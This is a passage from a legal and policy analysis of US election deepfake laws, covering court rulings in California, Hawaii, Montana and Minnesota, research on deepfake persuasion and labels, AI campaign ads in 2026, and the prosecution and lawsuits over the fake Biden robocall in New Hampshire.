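To judge a report under such a law, a platform would also have to find out whether a particular person ever said a particular thing. The court counted at least 866 candidates covered by AB 2655 in 2026, and possibly hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide. FIRE and TechFreedom point out that a deepfake may quote its target accurately. They cite a recent Republican advertisement that used a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, to attack him with his own written words. A court might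 avoid that problem by treating written words as something a candidate did "say," but a platform with 72 hours to decide could not be sure a court would do so.

### Can the truth catch up?

FIRE and TechFreedom argue that counterspeech works especially well in politics, where a candidate has supporters, opponents and reporters listening. They also say California has no evidence that deepfakes have meaningfully affected an American election. Alliance Defending Freedom notes that the state's own expert called research on the effects of deepfakes "limited."

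Experiments give the challengers some support. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger tested 5,750 Americans. Some watched deepfake videos of fabricated scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren, while others got the same stories as audio or text. Up to half found the videos credible, but the videos were no more convincing than the audio or text.

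Christopher Lucas was also an expert witness for the plaintiffs. In their brief, they report his conclusion that deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects "as compared to false textual information," and call the wider worry speculative. The comparison shows that a fake video is about as dangerous as a fake headline, which weakens the case for a law that bans only the video. It does not show that either is harmless, and a lie that half the audience finds credible is a serious problem for the candidate it concerns.

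People may also believe a video without changing their minds. For *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues used 72 persuasive clips and showed each of 7,609 Americans some messages as videos and others as transcripts. Participants were more likely to believe that an event had happened if they saw it on video, but video affected their attitudes only slightly more than text did. The clips were ordinary political videos rather than deepfakes, so the result applies to fakes only by analogy.

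A deepfake can still lower viewers' opinion of a politician. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a video altered so that a Christian Democratic leader appeared to joke about the crucifixion. Those participants thought less of him than viewers of the unaltered video did, though not of his party overall. No participants received the false quotation as text, so the study can't show whether video did more damage than text would have.

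None of these comparisons tests Mendez's premise that a correction repairs the damage. An earlier British experiment comes closer. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people either a short clip or the full version of a well-known fake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The full version reveals that an actor is supplying the voice. About 16% of all participants believed the fake, and the short clips did not deceive significantly more people than the full version. But over a third of those who saw a short clip were unsure whether it was real, compared with about 28% of those who saw the reveal. Uncertain viewers also trusted news on social media less.

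A reveal inside the video is counterspeech under ideal conditions because it reaches every viewer immediately, yet it still left more than a quarter of them unsure. A note on X appears later and helps only the people who see it. FIRE and TechFreedom also cite an article on "inoculation" as evidence that counterspeech is already working, but inoculation means preparing people before they see a fake, which is closer to public education.

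The research supports Mendez's doubt that deepfakes are uniquely dangerous more strongly than it supports his confidence in counterspeech. All four studies predate today's video generators. They still don't show that the alternatives would fail, which California had to prove.

### Redrafting the ban

A legislature could try to answer each of Mendez's objections. It would drop the test of harm to a candidate's prospects to remove the viewpoint problem, and this would also reduce the vagueness considerably. It would also apply the same rule to candidates, broadcasters and satirists, delete the parody notice, let only injured people sue, and replace likely harm with an injury that the law already recognizes.

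Two clauses could result. One follows Mendez's suggestion about voting procedures:

*No one may distribute a realistic fake recording, knowing that it is fake, that misstates when, where or how to vote, in order to keep someone from voting.*

The other follows defamation law:

*A person may sue anyone who distributes a realistic fake recording of that person, knowing that it is fake or recklessly disregarding the risk, if viewers reasonably take it as fact and it damages that person's reputation.*

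The table applies AB 2839 and both new clauses to six fakes, all posted a week before an election. Tate's video of Ruiz is the invented example from the opening section.

| Fake recording | AB 2839 | Voting clause | Reputation clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls's Harris video | Covered without the large notice, on the court's reading | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Tate's video of Ruiz promising to close hospitals | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful |
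| A candidate announces that she is quitting the race | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful |
| An election official admits throwing away ballots | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the official sues and proves damage |
| An election official gives the wrong polling day | Doubtful | Covered if meant to keep people from voting | Doubtful |
| A candidate rescues a child from a flood that never happened | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

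The voting clause would probably have the best chance in court, but it would cover none of the four fakes that AB 2839 clearly covered. It would cover a fake that gives the wrong polling day, which AB 2839 may have missed because such a lie keeps people from voting without necessarily making them doubt the result. The reputation clause would cover perhaps one or two of the four, but California hardly needs it because defamation law already does nearly the same thing.

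A legislature that wanted to keep Tate's video and the fake withdrawal could instead shorten the period and require proof of intent to deceive voters. FIRE and TechFreedom's argument leaves some room for this, since they object to a ban that starts four months before an election and say counterspeech works better the further away the election is. Such a law would still restrict speech based on its content, and it would need a clearer test than harm to "electoral prospects."

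California would also have trouble choosing when the ban should apply. Counties mail a ballot to every active registered voter about a month before election day, and many people return theirs early. A correction published the morning after a deepfake appears is too late for someone who voted that night. That is a reason to start the ban when ballots go out, but not three months earlier.

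## Narrower election laws in Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Legislators in Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota each limited the scope of their election deepfake laws. Hawaii's Act 191 applied only to people who acted recklessly, and it exempted anyone who labeled a fake. Montana required only a label and exempted satire. Minnesota's ban covers people who intend to hurt a candidate or influence the election, and before a general election it takes effect when absentee voting begins. Federal judges have ruled against the Hawaii and Montana laws. Minnesota's law, the only one of the three without an exception for labeled fakes, is still in force because no court has decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

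| | Hawaii (2024) | Montana (2025) | Minnesota (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker must intend or risk | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party, or to deceive a voter | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result |
| Exception for labeled fakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exception for satire | No | Yes | No |
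| When it applies | February to the general election | 60 days before an election | 90 days before a party convention, and once absentee voting begins |
| Position in December 2026 | Permanently blocked | Blocked for two plaintiffs | In force |

### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's House passed the Act unanimously in 2024, and only one senator voted against it, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, had asked for an exemption for parody and satire, but legislators did not add one.

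The Act applied to "materially deceptive media," a term with four conditions:

- It is an advertisement.
- It shows a person saying or doing something that the person did not say or do.
- A reasonable viewer or listener would believe it.
- Someone made it with AI or other "digital technology."

The Act defined "advertisement" as almost any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side. It exempted bumper stickers but covered a voter's own Facebook post. To violate the Act, a speaker also had to act in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters." The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election. In 2026 that would have been about nine months, more than twice as long as California's 120 days.

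Speakers could avoid liability by adding a notice that the material had been manipulated and showed something that did not happen. In videos and images, the notice had to be in letters at least as large as the largest other text, and in videos it had to stay on screen throughout. Sound recordings had to include a spoken notice at the beginning and the end. Anyone who made a fake out of existing material also had to tell viewers where to find the original.

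A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and a speaker who meant to cause violence or bodily harm committed a felony. The person shown could sue for damages, and so could any organization representing voters likely to be deceived.

Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers, wanted to campaign against Governor Josh Green, who had signed the Act. She planned to post an AI-generated image of President Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat, and others of Green holding signs. One sign would read "Free speech is cancelled," and another would say that satire and parody need labels. Under the Act, she would have had to print the notice in letters as large as those on Green's signs. She refused, and in June 2025 she sued along with the Babylon Bee, the satirical website that also challenged California's laws.

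### The ruling in Babylon Bee v. Lopez

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the Act on January 30, 2026, three days before it would have applied to that year's election. U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) first addresses standing. The state said the plaintiffs had nothing to fear because no reasonable viewer takes satire for fact. Park pointed out that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news, and that O'Brien's images looked "remarkably like Governor Green." The state had also never promised not to prosecute. It argued that O'Brien faced no threat because she planned to keep quiet, but self-censorship is the injury that lets a speaker sue before posting.

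So the plaintiffs established standing by showing that their satire might fool people. Park held that the Act was invalid even as applied to a realistic picture of Trump endorsing Green, which is not obviously a joke and might well cost Green votes in a heavily Democratic state. Commentators mostly describe the case as a victory for jokes. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, compares O'Brien's images to the mock advertisement about Jerry Falwell in *Hustler*, but the Supreme Court protected that advertisement partly because nobody could have believed it.

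The state conceded that the Act singled out speech by subject, and Park applied strict scrutiny. She did not find that it discriminated by viewpoint on its face. California's law had banned only fakes that hurt a candidate, whereas Hawaii's also covered flattering ones if they might change votes. Park thought the effect would be one-sided anyway, because candidates don't sue over fakes that help them. Defamation law is one-sided in the same way, so this objection is weak by itself. But covering flattering fakes that might change votes created another problem, because nearly all campaign speech is meant to change how people vote.

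Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in the integrity of its elections. The record didn't show whether legislators had considered any actual example of a deepfake affecting an election, and the studies before her did not confirm the legislators' claim that deepfakes lead to electoral violence. But the state's experts had cited research suggesting that deepfakes confuse voters and reduce trust in news.

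The Act failed because Park thought Hawaii had less restrictive alternatives. She named three:

- **Counterspeech.** The state could answer fakes with facts or publish a database of them. Its expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for this. Christopher Lucas, who was also an expert for the challengers in California, replied that the same is true of written lies and that crowdsourced fact-checking reduces their spread.
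- **Education.** Both sides' experts agreed that people with better media skills are less likely to believe deepfakes. The state's expert objected mainly that teaching those skills would cost more than a ban, and Park answered that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency."
- **Existing law.** Hawaii's election fraud statute already forbids knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when, where and how to vote. The state also conceded that much of what the Act restricted was defamation.

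The finding on counterspeech is the weakest of these. Park decided the case on summary judgment, without a trial, when a judge is not supposed to weigh conflicting evidence, but she found counterspeech viable "despite the competing evidence." Education is also limited, because even a voter with excellent media skills can't tell from a perfect fake whether Trump endorsed Green.

The argument about existing law is much stronger, and the state barely answered it. A fake video of a candidate quitting the race is one of the most damaging deepfakes that could appear on the eve of an election. The judge in the California case had suggested a law limited to lies about voting procedures, which would not cover that video. Hawaii's fraud statute appears to cover the false claim that a candidate has quit, whether it is made with AI or in a printed leaflet. Other states could copy that statute to deal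 with the worst election deepfakes without writing a law that mentions deepfakes.

On overbreadth, the California judge had largely skipped the comparison of constitutional and unconstitutional applications that *Moody* requires. Park made the comparison "in an abundance of caution," because the Supreme Court has excused courts from it only when a law discriminates by viewpoint. The Act did not define "digital technology," so it might cover any edited photograph, and the state's lawyer admitted that it applied to a private message that only one person sees. Park concluded that the unconstitutional applications would consistently outweigh the others. Her comparison is fuller than the California judge's but still one-sided, because she did not estimate how many realistic, seriously deceptive fakes the Act would have stopped.

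Park held that the Act's recklessness requirement, which Hawaii's lawyers had presented as a limit, made the Act more vague. Speakers had to guess how likely a post was to affect an election, and officials would judge the same risk according to their own biases.

Recklessness is not usually a vague standard. Under *Counterman*, it protects people who don't realize that others will find their words threatening. Hawaii's version was a problem because the risk that the speaker had to disregard was the risk of changing votes. Anyone who criticizes a governor in an election year knows that the criticism may reduce the governor's vote, and O'Brien hoped it would. The standard therefore didn't distinguish a hoaxer or a comedian from an ordinary campaigner. Requiring that the speaker knew the picture would deceive people would have distinguished the hoaxer from the comedian.

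**Compelled speech.** Park treated the label as a further restriction on content rather than a way to save the Act, and she quoted the California judge's remark that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." She added that under Ninth Circuit precedent, even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it applies to noncommercial speech. A smaller notice would therefore have faced the same test, though it would have been easier to defend. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the whole Act as a disclaimer requirement, which is fair because the Act allowed any fake that carried the notice.

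Hawaii did not appeal, so no appeals court will review Park's reasoning in this case. Her decision doesn't bind other judges. In May 2026 the state agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025).

### Montana's mailers

Montana's Senate Bill 25 came closer to a pure disclosure law. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the law applies to AI-generated content that shows a candidate or party, if the speaker means to damage their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter." Campaigns may not distribute such content within 60 days of an election unless it carries a disclaimer. The law exempts satire, parody and genuine news coverage.

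In spring 2026, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters mailers about three Republicans running in legislative primaries. The committee's treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican state senator. The committee added pride flags and pronoun buttons to real photographs of two of the candidates, Jennifer Carlson and Eric Albus, and accused them of voting to fund "woke nonsense." A third mailer showed Representative Llew Jones at a gas pump, with a sign giving the price of fuel as an arm and a leg.

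All three mailers led to complaints to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus. Carlson told Drew, in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, that the statute doesn't forbid people to lie about her or alter her photograph. "It requires them to disclose that they did and they didn't," she said.

The most misleading part of the mailers was arguably the text, although some voters may well have believed that Carlson had waved the flag. The vote in question was on a routine bill that gives grants to museums, symphonies and similar groups. Drew found from the records that the 2023 bill had passed the House 95 to 5 and the Senate 37 to 12, and that Bartel had voted for it. Senate Bill 25 dealt with the flag and the button, but would have allowed the same accusation next to an unaltered photograph. A reporter supplied the missing context before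 the primary, as judges who favor counterspeech would hope, but many people who got the mailer probably never read the article.

Gallus's office wrote to Bartel on April 29 that it was investigating Carlson's complaint. A week later, Bartel and the committee sued. They said in the lawsuit that they risked fines and up to two years in prison. The investigation remained open through the June primary. On August 20, the day before a hearing on a preliminary injunction, Gallus told the court that the images "fall squarely" within definitions of satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers, suggests that Gallus was trying to avoid a ruling on the law.

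Whatever his motive, the delay shows the limits of an exemption for satire. Gallus said he needed no more facts to decide that the mailers were satirical, so he could presumably have decided this in April. Instead, the people who made them were under investigation for nearly four months for something the statute allowed. A rival who wants to silence a mailer only needs the complaint to stay open until election day. Montana could reduce this problem by requiring its regulator to rule on a claim of satire within a few days.

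Judge Susan Watters granted the injunction on September 16. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the promised dismissals did not end the case. Bartel and his committee had planned more AI-generated advertisements for the general election. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Watters considered their fear of enforcement legitimate because of what had happened in the primary.

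Watters then found that the law discriminates by both content and viewpoint. It covers AI images that injure a candidate's reputation, but a committee that wanted to flatter Carlson could have used an unlabeled AI image of her holding a hunting rifle, unless it meant to deceive voters. The state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but the law was not narrowly tailored to serve it. Because the plaintiffs had raised a serious First Amendment question, they also met the remaining tests for an injunction, including irreparable harm. Montana's lighter approach ran into much the same objections as California's ban. A law that relied only on the words "otherwise deceive a voter" would have been better, because those words apply to both flattering and hostile fakes.

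The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters relied on the limit that *Trump v. CASA* set on broad injunctions, and Bartel needed only an order allowing his own advertisements. Another committee that copied his mailer in October would still have had to label it, claim the satire exemption or bring its own lawsuit. That lawsuit would have had a good chance of succeeding, but few small campaigns can afford one. Park's order in Hawaii was much broader in effect, because it was a final judgment that barred the officials from enforcing the Act and did not limit that protection to the plaintiffs.

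California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents strongly favor standing for people who challenge speech laws before enforcement. Park relied on several of those precedents, so the three defeats are less independent than they look. The Babylon Bee has since sued over New Mexico's disclosure law, arguing that a label "spoils the joke," according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire* (2026). New Mexico is in the Tenth Circuit, so different judges will consider the argument.

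### Minnesota's law and the people who could not challenge it

Minnesota made it a crime in 2023 to disseminate an election deepfake without the consent of the person shown. Whoever disseminates it must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard that possibility, and must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, and a second within five years up to five years in prison. A candidate convicted under the law can also lose the nomination or the office.

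These penalties are heavier than Hawaii's, and the intent requirement excludes few political speakers, since campaigns aim to influence the result. The law is better drafted in two other respects. Its recklessness requirement applies to whether the item is fake, so it protects people who share a deepfake they honestly believe is real. And since a 2024 amendment, the ban before a primary or general election has started when absentee voting starts, because from then on a correction may come too late for some voters.

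Christopher Kohls, whose parody of Kamala Harris led to the California case, sued over Minnesota's law in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his videos. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026. The law stands "for now," in the words of MPR News' headline (*Minnesota law restricting deepfakes close to elections holds up in federal court*, 2026), because neither court decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

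Kohls lost for lack of standing because the statute doesn't cover his videos. He labels them as parody, so a reasonable person would not take them for real. California had undermined the same argument by saying that a voter could have believed the Harris video. In practice, the ruling gives labeled parody in Minnesota much of the protection that an express exemption would. It helps less when someone reposts a video without the label, as Elon Musk did with the Harris video.

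Franson was denied a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law passed before suing. Judge Frank reasoned similarly about xAI's delay in the case on nudification tools. Watters treated a serious free-speech claim as nearly enough for an injunction, while the Minnesota judges asked why someone suffering a First Amendment injury had waited so long to sue. Delay doesn't defeat the lawsuit, however, so Franson could still ask for a final ruling on the law.

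Musk's company X Corp. brought a separate challenge in 2025, based on the First Amendment and Section 230. *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*, an article from the law firm Haynes Boone, reports that Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case but let the Section 230 claim go ahead. In December 2025 the court held that X also lacked standing. The statute would seldom apply to a platform anyway, because a company that only hosts a user's video rarely intends to injure a candidate.

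There was no public report of a prosecution under Minnesota's law by early December 2026. The law may have deterred some people, but nobody can tell how many. The lack of prosecutions also makes it harder to challenge, because a defendant facing charges would have standing and would not need to explain a delay in challenging it. The law could stay in force for years if prosecutors never use it.

### The expert who cited studies that did not exist

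The state's evidence in Kohls's case included a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock wrote that deepfakes are a serious danger to elections and hard to counter. Kohls's lawyers found that two of the articles he cited did not exist. A third citation named the wrong authors. Hancock stood by his conclusions. He said he had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft the declaration, and that it had apparently filled in places where he had left himself a note to add a citation.

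Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version. She accepted that the mistake was unintentional but thought it had destroyed the expert's credibility with the court. The exclusion did not change the result, because she ruled on standing and delay, which don't depend on how dangerous deepfakes are. If she had reached strict scrutiny, the state would have had to prove that danger without one of its two experts. California and Hawaii both lost largely because they could not prove that milder measures would fail, so losing an expert on that question could have been decisive.

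### Do labels change what people believe?

Legislators often choose labels because they seem to inform voters without silencing anyone. A state defending a label requirement under strict scrutiny would need evidence that labels work, and the experimental results are mixed.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made participants rate both true and false headlines as less accurate, but its effect was only a third as large as that of a "false" label. This makes sense because "AI-generated" describes how an item was made, not whether it is accurate. Hawaii's notice was more informative because it had to say that the events shown did not occur.

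In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, after warning some of them that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence, but many people still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. The study did not involve politicians, about whom viewers usually already have opinions, but it casts doubt on the assumption that voters will ignore a video they know is fake. The same doubt applies to the counterspeech that Park preferred.

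Labels can also affect people's opinion of the speaker. In a 2024 experiment, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 Americans ads from fictional candidates, some with the disclaimers that Florida or Michigan requires. Many participants did not notice the labels. Participants who saw a labeled attack ad thought less of the candidate who had run it, but the label did little to protect the candidate under attack. The label also hurt candidates who had used AI harmlessly, so it did not penalize only deception.

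A small label burdens speech less, but viewers may miss it. A more conspicuous one may fill the screen, as in California and Hawaii, and may still not prevent all the damage. The best compromise is probably a short, plain statement inside the image, such as "This did not happen," required only when the speaker intends the audience to believe the fake. Such speakers are the least likely to comply, so the law would work mainly by making it easier to punish speakers who omit the label.

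### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

If labels make voters dislike a campaign, it has a reason to leave them off. Fortune reported in October 2026 that by October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to a count that Nieman Lab reported in November. That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so the growth rate mostly reflects how little campaigns had used AI before. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced about 90% of the advertisements.

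The 70% figure does not measure how often campaigns broke the law. Many of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, a use that most deepfake laws don't cover. Others were true deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Some of the videos ran in states that require no label, or outside the period when a label was required. To measure compliance, researchers would have to count only realistic fakes of real people that appeared where and when a state required disclosure.

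## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire

In January 2024, a fake call in Joe Biden's voice went out to thousands of New Hampshire voters. Officials and voters pursued the political consultant behind it, Steve Kramer, under older laws about elections and telephones, rather than laws written for election deepfakes like those in California, Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota. Kramer was an unusually easy target because he left a trail of emails and, about five weeks after the call, admitted what he had done. A jury still acquitted him, and he has refused to pay either a $6 million federal fine or the damages that a court awarded to three voters.

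### How Kramer made the call

At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the 2024 Democratic primary calendar, but the state voted early anyway, on January 23. Biden did not put his name on the ballot, and supporters asked voters to write it in.

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, describes the scheme. On the Saturday before the vote, Kramer sent a script to a New Orleans street magician who could clone voices with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid $150 for the recording on his son's behalf. In it, Biden's cloned voice calls a supposed Republican plot "a bunch of malarkey," using one of his favorite words, and tells listeners to "save your vote for the November election" because "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this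 Tuesday."

Kramer gave the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends recorded calls. He told the company to spoof the calls, making them appear to come from the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run the write-in campaign. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls using equipment from an affiliate, Life Corporation. The voters who later sued put the number at 13,235. Neither figure measures how many people listened, because some calls went to answering machines.

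Strangers began calling Sullivan back while she was out to dinner. She reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning, and the White House confirmed that day that the recording was fake. Voters who followed the news could therefore learn this before the polls opened, but nobody appears to have measured how many others stayed home.

Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, but calls pass through companies that keep records. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that had put many of the robocalls onto the public network. Lingo named Life, and in a February 7 reply to a subpoena, Life identified Kramer as the client. The public learned of his role on February 23, when the magician spoke to NBC News. Investigators can rarely identify the owner of a nudify site in so few steps.

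### The criminal trial

New Hampshire charged Kramer in May 2024 under two statutes, neither of which mentions AI. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) quotes both. The first makes it a felony to knowingly attempt to "prevent or deter another person from voting" with deceptive or misleading information, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone stayed home. The second makes it a misdemeanor to make a phone call while posing as a candidate. Prosecutors initially brought one count under each statute for each of 13 voters, and took 11 of each to trial.

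The impersonation statute did not fit Kramer's conduct well. It seems to describe someone who claims on the phone to be a candidate, but Kramer had neither dialed the numbers nor spoken, so the state had to argue that he was legally responsible for what others did on his instructions. Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, also pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

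Kramer's first defense to the felony charges was that he wanted to warn the country about AI. He testified that he had made this his New Year's resolution and thought of the call as "my one good deed this year," according to Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). This doesn't fully answer the charge, since he could have tried to deter voters to make his warning more alarming. But jurors who believed him could have concluded that he was trying to make news and did not care whether anyone voted.

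The evidence of Kramer's motive was mixed. He said he had picked Sullivan's number because he knew she would contact the police and the press, which would suggest that he did not want the deception to last. But prosecutors told the jury that he had invented a client's name in an email and had not contacted the authorities until the magician exposed him. Sullivan testified that she did not believe his explanation.

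Kramer's second defense was that the primary was not a real election. He called it a meaningless straw poll because the DNC had not approved it, and Reid presented the robocall as commentary on the party's treatment of New Hampshire. Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025) reports that prosecutors had tried to keep this argument out of the trial. Judge Elizabeth Leonard let the jury hear about the DNC's actions because they bore on Kramer's intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had held a primary as defined by law, though they did not have to accept this.

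Reid also said the recording never told anyone not to vote. The first half dozen voters to testify disagreed. "How else would one take it?" asked one of them, a retired lawyer. But under cross-examination they all said the call had not deterred them, and that they had never believed voting in the primary would keep them from voting in November. Their answers were no defense to a charge of attempting to deter voters, though they may have made the attempt look less serious.

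On June 13, 2025, the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, inferred that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense, but no juror appears to have explained the verdict publicly. The jurors may have doubted that the primary counted, that Kramer meant to keep anyone from voting, or that the message was deceptive enough.

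The verdict casts doubt on one of the remedies that the federal judge in California preferred to a ban on election deepfakes. He suggested forbidding only checkable falsehoods about when, where or how to vote. New Hampshire's suppression statute also covers misleading information, and prosecutors still lost. They would have had an even harder case under the judge's version, because "Save your vote" implies that nobody can vote in both elections, but the recording never says so. A deepfake law might not have helped much either. Minnesota's, for example, requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and Kramer denied trying to influence an election.

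### The FCC's fines

The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID information with intent "to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value." Most of this was easy to prove against Kramer, because the number was not his and he had chosen it himself. The FCC did not need a legal definition of a deepfake, and it noted that a violation is "not dependent on the content of the call."

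The content still mattered to intent. The FCC relied on Kramer's imitation of Biden, and on the false suggestion that voters had to choose between January and November, to show that he meant to defraud voters. That is close to what the jury later considered. But the FCC also found that Kramer meant to harm Sullivan by exposing her to a stream of calls from confused strangers. This second finding would hold even if the recording had contained only fair political opinion.

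The FCC proposed a $6 million fine, or $2,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had individually verified. It had doubled its starting figure of $1,000 a call because the conduct was deliberate and egregious. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine was the first the agency had proposed over generative AI. Kramer never formally contested it, and the FCC made it final in September 2024, eight months after the calls.

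Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that Kramer was still refusing to pay the FCC's fine in November 2025, and no payment had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The FCC can't seize the money itself. It can refer the debt to the Justice Department, which would have to sue, and Kramer could then dispute the findings in court.

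Lingo Telecom had much more to lose by ignoring the FCC. Carriers digitally sign each call to tell other carriers how confident they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating without checking. On February 6, 2024, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other carriers that they could block all of its traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers and their numbers more carefully. The case depended on how Lingo had vouched for the number, so nobody had to decide whether it knew what was in the recording.

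### The League of Women Voters' suit

The League of Women Voters, which encourages people to vote, sued Kramer and the companies in March 2024 together with three voters who had received the call. All three had recognized it as fake and voted anyway. They relied on four laws:

- **The Voting Rights Act of 1965**, which forbids anyone to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" people for voting, or to attempt it.
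- **The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991**, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice."
- **A New Hampshire law on recorded political messages**, which must state who is behind the call and who is paying for it.
- **A New Hampshire law on the origin of campaign calls**, which forbids callers to misrepresent it.

The Voting Rights Act claim was the most ambitious, because the provision it relied on concerns intimidation and does not mention deception. Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that the call was at most misinformation. In March 2025, Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claim. He reasoned that the recording threatened listeners by suggesting that they could lose their vote in November if they voted in the primary, and by warning that voting in the primary would help elect Donald Trump.

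The first is plausible if a listener took "save your vote" literally. The second is much weaker, since campaigns constantly warn that voting the wrong way will help the other side. In its *Response in opposition to plaintiffs' objections to the magistrate judge's report* (2024), the Coolidge Reagan Foundation accused the League of turning a law against racist violence into a "bludgeon" against opponents' political expression. That is unfair to a case about a forged message from the president. But if courts treated every warning about helping the other side as a threat, the Act would restrict much lawful campaigning and would face the First Amendment objections that defeated California's law.

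The companies answered the more mundane claim, under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, by arguing that political campaigns may send recorded calls to landlines without consent. McAuliffe replied that even those calls must give people a working way to opt out, and this one told them to phone Sullivan. He could therefore let the claim proceed without deciding whether Biden had said anything. The FCC had announced in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Act, but a recording by a human impressionist would have broken the same opt-out rule.

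Voice Broadcasting and Life settled. In a judgment approved in May 2025, they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and agreed to a plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025). Kramer never appeared in court, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, in which the court accepts their factual claims as true.

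In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended a judgment against Kramer. She wrote that his acquittal did not protect him, because the suit involved different statutes and the plaintiffs only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not. Each voter was entitled to $500 under federal law and $2,000 under state law, and she tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. McAuliffe approved her report on November 20, 2025. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay this award either, since a jury had already acquitted him.

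The result is a fairly weak precedent because nobody argued Kramer's side, although the League of Women Voters called it a "critical precedent." Courts also disagree about whether private citizens may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act. Newsday reported that the Justice Department had supported the League on that point, but Saint-Marc only assumed that private citizens could sue.

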